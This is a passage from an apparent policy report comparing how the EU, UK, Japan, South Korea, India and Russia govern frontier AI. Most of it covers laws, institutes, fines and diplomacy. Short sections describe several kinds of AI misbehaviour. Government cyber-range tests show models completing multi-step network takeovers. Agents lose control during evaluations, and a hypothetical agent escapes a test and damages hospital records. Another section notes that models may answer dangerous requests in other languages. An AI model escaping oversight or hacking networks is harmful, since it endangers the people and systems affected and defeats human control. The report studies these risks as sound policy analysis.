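The EU has a common foreign and security policy, but its members normally have to agree on decisions unanimously. Hungary under Viktor Orbán used this rule to block or delay joint decisions on Ukraine. Members' interests in military AI also differ. France has a large arms industry, while Austria has campaigned for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The EU could probably still adopt a statement of principles on human control.

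Members also disagree about civilian AI. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct, before accepting the final compromise. Many members later missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce other parts of the Act. Those delays matter less for frontier models, because the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for the companies that provide them.

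### Does the Act hold Europe back?

Critics say that Europe regulates a technology it barely produces. Large American companies can afford lawyers and other compliance costs more easily than European start-ups can. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They objected partly to the uncertainty of preparing for rules before the guidance was ready.

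The case that the Act holds Europe back in AI is weaker for the frontier rules than for the rest of the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, and most European start-ups train far below the threshold. The high-risk rules, which the Omnibus delayed, affect far more European companies. Europe was also behind before the Act became law in 2024, and its shortages of private investment and computing power are more obvious causes.

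Supporters add that businesses will buy more AI if they trust it, but there is little direct evidence for this yet. A better defence of the frontier rules is that they require practices leading developers mostly say they already follow. That also limits how much safety the rules add, except where a company would otherwise have dropped those practices once testing became expensive.

American pressure may matter more than either argument. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States. The Commission could respond by enforcing the Act slowly, which would not require amending it.

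### How the UK gets to see models

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research body inside the British government, not a regulator. Its staff test models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, try to defeat the models' safeguards, and study whether people can keep control of more capable systems.

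No law gives AISI access to models. Developers grant access voluntarily, often before release, and the government has signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies have reason to cooperate because they get free testing from specialists who can draw on the government's knowledge of security threats, and they can tell customers that an outside body has examined the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing.

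The arrangement broke down in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked frontier developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but developers often give testers only a few weeks before release, so a wait of that length could take up most of the available time. The companies had been willing to share their models, but British officials could do nothing when the White House asked the companies to stop.

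Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers and to research verification, meaning ways to check what a developer or another government is doing. They argue that Britain could act as an honest broker because AISI doesn't belong to either AI superpower. The September episode makes that harder to believe for American models, but verification research needs less access to unreleased models. It would also help with one of the main obstacles to any agreement between the United States and China.

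### What AISI has found

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent can attack safely. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to taking it over. A single missed step can stop the attack, so the range is a harder test than a set of separate puzzles.

In tests published in March 2026, AISI gave each model a budget of 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. On a second range, a seven-step attack on industrial controls, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

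A month later AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the company range. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The range had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that the model could sometimes take over a weakly defended network by itself, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-defended bank.

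If two governments tested the same model honestly but with different token budgets, one could find it safe and the other dangerous. An agreement to accept each other's test results would therefore need to fix the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

AISI has also tracked the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI first found this length doubling every eight months, then revised the doubling time to under five months by February. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 and the later one by more than 5. AISI says the strongest models released since February are improving even faster.

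Testing has its own dangers, as AISI found with Kimi K3. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen listed independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of agents. Any government that promises to test dangerous models for its partners will need secure facilities as well as skilled staff.

In a letter to the prime minister, published on 30 November, AISI wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it said it was highly uncertain. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Unlike the results from the cyber range, this is expert judgement about the future, but it carries some weight because few people outside the companies have tested as many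 unreleased models as AISI has.

### The missing frontier AI bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them.

Pressure from Parliament is growing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, the government has no right to examine a model, developers have no duty to report incidents, and no official can halt an unsafe release. The committee also notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law.

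The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee would keep this regulator separate from AISI, which is sensible because companies might show AISI's researchers less if the same people could fine them.

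A British regulator could ban a model from sale in the UK and inspect work at Google DeepMind's London offices, but it could not stop a training run in Texas. A company might delay or skip a British release if the rules became too demanding, since the UK is a much smaller market than the EU. That risk is a reason for the UK to copy the EU's duties where possible, so that companies can use the same documents for both.

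Prime Minister Andy Burnham has so far put more emphasis on international action. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he would use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would aim to ensure that people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public benefits from AI. All eight governments compared here belong to the G20.

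The same statement announced a cabinet committee on AI and support for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but no frontier AI bill. The cyber bill would require hospitals, energy companies, data centres and other essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would place no duties on the developer of an AI model used in an attack. Burnham is therefore asking other countries to agree that developers should report incidents and accept independent checks, though British law does not yet require either.

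### Disclosure in Brussels, expertise in London

The two systems would differ most clearly in an emergency. Suppose an American developer's agent escaped from a test and damaged hospital records in both Lyon and Leeds. If the Act applied, the AI Office could demand the developer's logs and risk assessments and fine it for misleading answers, while AISI could only ask for the documents. But if both agencies received the logs, AISI's staff would probably understand sooner what the agent had done and whether other models could repeat it.

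| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The Commission can order it | Developers choose to give it |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a model's sale | Yes, across the EU | None specific to frontier AI |
| Testing experience | New, with help from outside experts | Since 2023 |
| Highest fine under frontier AI rules | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No such rules |

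The Commission is trying to fill its gap in expertise. Its scientific panel includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. With money and recruitment, the EU could gain more expertise within a few years. Britain could get legal powers faster, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants.

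Until then, the two would do better to cooperate. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it isn't clear that staff from a foreign government's institute would qualify. Trade secrets would be another difficulty. Agreeing on common tests would be a simpler first step. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and several national institutes already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

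### The five tests

On capability, the EU's strength is its market, which lets it set conditions for any developer that wants European customers, including a Chinese one. It would struggle, though, to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and it has no power over a model that a company keeps for itself or sells only outside Europe. The UK has Google DeepMind's London staff and AISI's expertise, but little control over the models it tests.

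The EU and the UK are both willing to join more commitments than the United States is. The EU already imposes testing and incident reporting on companies, so a joint commitment to do the same would require little change from it and would answer some of the complaints about competitiveness. It would probably resist any agreement that required it to weaken the AI Act. The British government has backed its speeches with money, including an extra £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It has been less willing to risk a dispute with American companies by legislating.

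Of the EU's results, legal power is the best for commercial models and the worst for military ones. The UK's position is almost the reverse. British ministers control the armed forces and intelligence agencies and could keep a promise about how those bodies use AI, but they can't yet promise that a developer will hand over a model or report an accident.

Partners could check much of what the EU and the UK do. They can read EU law and would hear of a large fine or a recall, but developers' safety reports to the AI Office are mostly confidential. AISI publishes many of its methods and results, and other institutes with access to the same model can run the same software on it. British military and intelligence work would be as hard to inspect as any other country's.

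The AI Act is more durable than any American executive order, because changing it takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and a large majority of member states. But they agreed in the Omnibus to postpone duties after industry objected, and the Commission could enforce the rules leniently to avoid a trade dispute. AISI has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, so the institute looks secure. Its access to American models is much less secure, and a British promise that depends on that access would last only as long as the US government allowed the access to continue.

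## Japan and South Korea: two allies with different laws and a hold on the chip supply

South Korea's AI law includes fines and a safety duty for the largest models, and Japan's includes neither. So far, South Korea's law has required about as little of frontier developers as Japan's, because the Korean government has postponed most enforcement and said in January 2026 that no existing model met the criteria for the safety duty. Japan is now drafting penalties.

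### Japan's law without penalties

The Japanese parliament approved the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and wider use of AI. Article 7 of the Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) says that companies that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, but the law has no penalty for refusing. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice. The law doesn't mention foreign companies, but parliamentary discussions made clear that it should apply to them, according to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

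If criminals used an American chatbot to break into a Japanese bank, Japanese officials could ask the developer for an explanation and advise it to improve its safeguards, but the developer could ignore both requests. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), the government acknowledged in a November 2026 document that some companies had already ignored official inquiries.

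In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its later plans suggest why it changed course. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), also from the Cabinet Office, lists population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages as problems that AI could help solve. It also acknowledges that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. A strict law could give cautious Japanese companies another reason to delay using or investing in AI.

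That argument is weaker for rules on frontier models, which would mostly bind a few foreign developers rather than the Japanese companies that buy their services. The main risk to adoption would be a developer withdrawing its model from Japan.

On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to Japan's AI law and require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Infobae, relying partly on other news outlets, reports that the new duties would apply only to high-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it.

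Officials would enforce the duties in stages, first recommending a correction, then ordering one if the company ignored the recommendation without a good reason. Only a company that disobeyed the order, or refused a demand for a report, would face a penalty. The outline does not specify the size of the fines, the deadline for incident reports or whether officials could inspect a company's premises. Because the duties depend on having users in Japan, a model that a developer uses only internally would probably fall outside them, as it does under China's registration rules.

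### The Hiroshima Process and its reports

Japan has been more ambitious abroad. In 2023, as president of the G7 group of rich democracies, it started the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing models before and after release, protecting them from theft and publishing their limitations.

The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for its mostly rich member countries, to find a way to monitor use of the code. The result was a questionnaire, launched in February 2025, in which organisations describe how they identify and manage risks, govern their AI work, label AI content and support safety research. The OECD publishes their answers in full.

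The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists 25 reports from the first round. Organisations filed another 35 in 2026, as of 19 November. Ten of these came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and two from South Korea. One of the Korean reports came from Fayston Preparatory School, and neither came from LG, SK Telecom or Upstage.

More reports don't necessarily mean better coverage of frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, but the OECD lists no report from Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. Many of the additional reports came from small firms and from users of AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP. Attracting them was partly the aim of version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) launched in May with a simpler format and different questions for developers and users. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete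 it. Mistral, Amazon and Japan's Preferred Networks were among them but had not filed by mid-November.

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, found several common practices. Many organisations attack their own models to find weaknesses, and some use AI tools to study how a model behaves, according to an OECD summary (2025). But the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* notes that their ways of identifying risks differ as much as the risks they worry about. This makes it hard to tell which of two companies is more careful by comparing their reports.

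The OECD doesn't check what companies write, and they face no penalty for describing their practices too generously. A joint commitment could still reuse the questionnaire, since leading American developers already know how to fill it in, but outside evaluators would need to confirm at least some of the answers.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places separate duties on high-impact systems, generative AI and high-performance models.

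High-impact systems can significantly affect people's safety or rights in fields such as nuclear power, health care, transport and lending. Companies that offer them must provide human oversight, explain how the systems work and have a plan to protect users. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the science ministry applies this category only to fully automated systems, and the government said in January that no Korean service qualified. Self-driving vehicles that need no human driver on certain routes might qualify later.

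The rules on generative AI affect far more companies. Providers must tell users when AI has produced content, and a realistic fake image, video or recording needs a notice that people can see or hear. For other content, hidden metadata is enough. These duties apply to companies that provide AI services, not to the people who use them. Public concern about sexual deepfakes helps explain the rules. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that police recorded 3,411 cases of online sexual crime in a year-long national crackdown, and that 35.2% involved deepfakes.

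Article 32 of the Act requires developers of high-performance models to assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and submit the results to the ministry. This article is the part of the Act most relevant to a commitment on frontier AI.

A foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if its global revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $680 million), its Korean revenue reaches 10 billion won, or it has more than a million daily users in the country. Cho says officials expect this to cover only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports, so officials have a contact who is subject to Korean law.

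The ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, but the highest fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Korea Herald reports that the government fines only companies that ignore a corrective order. But Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists failure to tell users about AI and failure to appoint a representative as grounds for a fine, and the Act's article on fines supports this. On either account, a developer that skipped its safety assessment would first receive an order and could avoid a fine by obeying it.

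The ministry has deferred even these fines, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The ministry could extend the delay beyond January 2027.

| | Japan now | Japan's draft amendment | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on frontier developers | Cooperate with the government | Block help with attacks and weapons, report serious harm | Assess and reduce risks, submit the results |
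| Power to give orders | None | Yes, after a company ignores a recommendation | Yes, including suspension of a service |
| Highest fine | None | Undecided; the newspaper Nikkei reported 100 million yen (about $627,000) | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Status | In force | Bill expected in 2027 | In force, with most enforcement deferred |

Some critics say the Korean law is too weak, while start-ups complain that it is vague and came too early. *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that officials weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% had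 no system for complying and nearly half were unfamiliar with the details. The newspaper Edaily reported in July that companies were still complaining about unclear criteria after six months.

Both groups have a point. A small company has to work out whether its loan-scoring tool is "high-impact", while the developers of the most powerful models have had no safety duty.

### Why no model met the Korean threshold

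The Act leaves the definition of a high-performance model to more detailed rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that combined a threshold, generally 10²⁶ FLOP, with risk-based criteria. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry then decided to finalise the Act's main decree largely as drafted. The 10²⁶ figure is therefore right, but crossing it doesn't automatically bring a model under the safety duty.

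The government said in January that no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. A rough calculation supports this for Korean models. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the country's largest models at the time, uses about 33 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token and trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the threshold. A Korean developer is very unlikely to have closed a gap that large since January.

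The government's answer is more surprising for foreign models, because public estimates had already put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, above 10²⁶ FLOP. Either the other criteria excluded Grok 4 or officials didn't rely on outside estimates. American developers rarely publish their training compute, so the ministry would need another way to get it. Until then, South Korea can't promise its partners safety reports on the models that worry them most.

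### Workers, home-grown models and two larger powers

Almost 30% of Japan's population is 65 or older, and many regions lack workers. The government therefore cares more about getting AI into factories, hospitals and local offices than about leading frontier AI development. It has started by giving 180,000 of its own officials access to a generative AI service. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called wider use of high-performance AI "essential for realizing the government's growth strategy", according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use*.

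South Korea is also ageing quickly, but its government puts more emphasis on building models. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of AI research at LG, presented the Basic Act as a foundation for becoming one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*. In 2025 the ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models with public support and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. In January 2026 it dropped two, including the team from the internet company Naver, which had used part of a Chinese model. The teams still need imported chips, and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply the country with more than 260,000.

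These priorities affect what each government would sign. Japan could accept strict limits on training frontier models with little harm to its own companies, as long as they kept access to foreign models. South Korea would lose more, because a limit set near today's level of compute could stop its developers from catching up.

Both countries depend on the United States for their defence. About 28,500 American troops are in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan. China is the largest trading partner of both, and it buys nearly a fifth of South Korea's exports. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip factories in China that need American permission to import some equipment. A dispute between the United States and China over chips could therefore hurt South Korea whichever side it supported.

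Japan has usually followed the US on chips. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export 23 types of chip-making equipment, in line with US controls on China. The policy shows that Japan can use its position in the supply chain, but it also gives China reason to see Japan as a party to its dispute with the US.

### Two small institutes

Both countries founded an AI safety institute in 2024, Japan in February and South Korea in November. Each began with at most a few dozen people. The Japanese government decided in late 2025 to double its institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). In its second AI plan, the government promises to recruit more technical staff and asks the institute to examine frontier models for threats to national security.

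| | Japan's institute | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Home | A government agency that promotes information technology | A state-funded electronics research institute |
| Legal basis | No specific article in the AI Promotion Act | The AI Basic Act |
| Power to demand a model | None; the draft amendment might give it technical investigations | None of its own; the science ministry can investigate companies |
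| Published work | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, and testing software | Policy research and model evaluations |

The Korean institute has the firmer position because it is founded in law, which a later government would have to change to remove that basis. Japan's institute has better access to at least one American developer, because Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with it in October 2025. Neither institute has published results on AI hacking ability as detailed as those the UK institute got from its simulated networks.

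The two countries' AI safety bodies held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty people attended, and the Korean team presented its methods for attacking models that handle images as well as text (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). Such cooperation could be especially useful for tests in Japanese and Korean, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and British or American testers could easily miss that.

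### Could they mediate between Washington and Beijing?

Convening a meeting requires a host that both sides are willing to visit. Mediation requires more, because each side has to trust the mediator with its proposals and believe the mediator isn't working for the other side.

Both governments have some experience bringing countries together on AI. Japan led the Hiroshima Process and plans to host an AI summit "at an early date". South Korea co-hosted the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A year later it hosted the APEC summit, where the members, including the United States and China, adopted a joint AI initiative. President Lee Jae-myung has also worked to improve relations with Beijing, and met Xi Jinping twice in about two months around the turn of 2026.

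The case for Japan as a mediator is weak. In November 2025 Takaichi suggested that Japan might respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China discouraged its citizens from travelling to Japan, stopped buying Japanese seafood and, in January 2026, restricted exports of goods with military uses. The Hiroshima Process doesn't give Japan another way to negotiate with China, because it began in a group that excludes China.

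Japan has also been cautious about committing itself. At a French-hosted meeting on AI security in 2026, Takaichi called international cooperation indispensable. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that her government then declined to sign the closing document, and that its chief spokesman explained that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. Japan may have been avoiding a text that Washington disliked, or it may have wanted to save the decisions for its own summit. Neither motive would reassure a government looking for a neutral mediator.

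South Korea is a more plausible candidate, but Chinese officials know that it relies on American troops and follows many American chip rules. It could host talks or prepare a technical agenda, for example on how to describe an incident so that both sides understand it the same way. Pressing either power for a concession would be much harder. If South Korea threatened to withhold memory chips, it would immediately hurt Samsung and SK Hynix, and it could no longer claim to be impartial.

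### The five tests

Japan and South Korea both meet the capability criterion for commitments to limit the buildup of computing power, because of their hold on the chip supply. They contribute much less to commitments about frontier models, because the American models their citizens use are under American control.

Their plans and joint workshop suggest that Japan and South Korea are both willing to share information about incidents and compare testing methods. They would be reluctant to sign anything that the United States openly opposed. Japan also emphasises human control of military AI and would probably accept a joint statement on that principle. Its defence ministry adopted a policy in November 2026 that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which is stronger than the previous wording, according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use,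 stresses human role*.

South Korea currently has more legal power over AI companies than Japan. If it promised that developers would report their safety assessments, it could order a company to comply, though it would first have to bring some models within the legal definition. Japan would have to rely on companies' cooperation until parliament passes the amendment. If the amendment keeps the reported fine, Japan's penalty would be about 30 times South Korea's, but still small for OpenAI or Google, which would worry more about an order to stop offering a service.

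Other governments could check much of how either country deals with companies. Both countries publish their laws and have a free press, and several Korean developers release open-weight models that anyone can test. But companies' submissions under Article 32 may stay confidential, and neither country opens its military systems to outsiders.

Both countries' AI policies have recently lasted through changes of leader. South Korea's parliament passed the Basic Act by a huge majority in December 2024, weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law, and the law took effect under his successor, who is from a rival party. The Hiroshima Process has continued through two changes of Japanese prime minister. American pressure is a bigger risk than domestic politics. In a trade deal in November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on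 digital services. The US government could use that promise to object if the first large penalties under the Basic Act fell on OpenAI or Google.

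## India and Russia: behind the frontier, and insistent on sovereignty

India and Russia could add little to an agreement on training or releasing frontier models, because neither has a leading developer or makes a part that leading developers need. The reasons to invite them are India's population and standing among developing countries, and Russia's nuclear weapons and hackers. Both governments worry about depending on foreign-controlled AI.

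### India's preference for existing law

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. One of their seven principles, called sutras, is "innovation over restraint", and they advise against a separate AI law for now. Regulators would rely on existing law and companies would use voluntary safeguards, while officials looked for gaps.

A year later, most new rules applied to particular sectors. In October 2026, for example, the telecoms regulator issued draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in the sector (Rai 2026, *TRAI & AI*). They propose risk assessments, human oversight and incident reports. But officials can enforce some sector rules more fully than others, according to *AI governance*, a Mint opinion column on the Guidelines' first year.

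Existing law is stronger on cyber incidents. Since 2022, organisations in India have had to report them, including attacks on AI systems, to the national computer emergency team within six hours. The shortest deadline in the EU's Code of Practice is two days. If an AI agent broke into an Indian bank, the government should hear about it the same day, but it would not learn from this rule that a developer abroad was testing a dangerous model.

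India's February 2026 rules on deepfakes are its strictest rules specifically for AI. Platforms must label realistic synthetic content and, where feasible, embed a permanent marker in the file. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and check the answer. Platforms must remove illegal content within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36. A platform that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The short deadline may lead platforms to remove lawful posts as a precaution. The rules cover what people publish, so they don't address a model that helps a criminal write malware.

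### From guidelines towards a law

India's government has recently moved towards legislation. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days, but said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the work, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

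India's IT ministry (MeitY) is considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models and may introduce a bill in the parliamentary session that begins early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*. Its consultation paper is late, and in early December the ministry explained the delay by citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

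India has retreated from such a rule before. In March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. A plan to make developers test models before launch will probably meet the same objections, although a threshold that exempted small models would answer many of them.

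India's AI safety institute is still mainly a plan. The government announced it in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. Mint reports that officials are working to make it operational, while NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* describes an institute as still under consideration. Either way, partners can't yet rely on it to test a frontier model.

### Public computing, languages and jobs

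The IndiaAI Mission pays for much of India's AI policy. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Private companies buy the chips, and the government helps start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent them cheaply. Business Standard counts more than 38,000 chips so far, rented at an average of about 115 rupees (a little over a dollar) an hour. Mint puts the total at more than 45,000 by June 2026.

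Those chips could train a larger model than India has produced. The first round of bids included 14,376 Nvidia H100s and H200s. In a single cluster, with each chip performing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 27 days. Renting them for that long at the average price would cost just over 1 billion rupees, around 1% of the Mission's budget. But ten companies own the chips from that round, and many users share them. India has chosen to spread its computing power widely, which suits a government that cares more about access than about building one leading model.

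Access depends partly on language. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a service that works well only in English would exclude most of the population. Jobs are a more sensitive issue because India's technology companies employ over six million people, many in software and support work that AI can increasingly do. In August 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would train 10 million young people in AI skills within a year.

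Officials also want more independence from foreign suppliers. The IT ministry's top civil servant, S Krishnan, warned in October that Indian data could be sent abroad and used to train proprietary models, and the government is turning to open-weight models that can run inside the country, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. The US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models gave the government another reason to do so. India will run models on chips from abroad until it has chips of its own design, which Vaishnaw hopes will be within three to four years, as Outlook Business' *Govt To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper In A Month* reports.

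India would therefore have a strong reason to oppose a ban on open-weight releases. Such a ban might reduce misuse, but Indian companies would have to rent more of their AI from American developers.

### India's objection to unequal treaties

India's concern about access has a precedent in its refusal to join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only five countries had done. India first exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

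Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory. It let the five keep their weapons while they negotiated on disarmament, with no deadline, but everyone else had to renounce them and accept international inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In 1996 India rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because it had no timetable for disarmament. Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, a few months after India tested five devices.

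The principle may also have been convenient. India lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested a bomb two years later, so India had reason to want its own under any treaty. But India's record on chemical weapons suggests that it objects more to unequal rules than to inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to destroy its stockpile. India joined, declared its stockpile and finished destroying it under international inspection in 2009. Chemical weapons mattered far less to India's security than nuclear ones, so the comparison supports India's argument but doesn't prove it.

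India has also accepted unequal terms when it got enough in return. In 2008 nuclear suppliers, at American urging, agreed to trade with India although it remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In exchange, India put many of its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its military ones closed to inspectors.

A cap on training compute at the level of today's largest models could repeat the structure that India rejected. American companies would keep the models they had already trained, and an Indian company that raised the money a few years later could not build a better one. India would more readily accept a rule that every model above a certain size must pass the same tests, wherever it was trained. Access to those models, or help with testing them, would make the rule more attractive.

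### Between BRICS and the Quad

India belongs to two groups with different aims. BRICS, which began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, wants developing countries to have more influence over international institutions. In 2025 its leaders called for the United Nations to be central to AI governance. The Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) cooperates on maritime security and supply chains, largely out of concern about China.

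Belonging to both lets India avoid depending on either. It has bought weapons and oil from Russia for years, but it distrusts China. After Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in June 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. India is not listed as a founder of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and minerals.

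India's relations with the United States have also been strained. In August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on most Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. India is unlikely to sign a safety agreement that looks like one bloc's project. It would more readily sign a text that both Washington and Beijing had accepted, provided Indian officials had helped write it.

### Putin's case for sovereign AI

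Russia's national AI strategy dates from 2019 and originally ran to 2030. It set goals for research, computing power and the use of AI across the economy. On 26 November 2026, President Vladimir Putin proposed updating it, extending it to 2036 and adding a national action plan, according to *IN BRIEF*, a summary of his speech by the Russian state news agency TASS.

In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He now says that even the latest AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority, and that investment should shift towards practical products. *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), from Sputnik, another state outlet, reports that he also pointed to the rising cost of the most advanced models and doubted that the companies building them would make money. Russia is short of workers, so the argument is reasonable, but it also serves as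 an excuse for Russia's failure to keep up.

Putin's idea of sovereignty is partly a response to sanctions. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Western companies stopped supporting their products in Russia. In his speech he warned against another situation in which someone abroad presses a button and everything stops. He also fears that foreign models could teach Russians foreign values.

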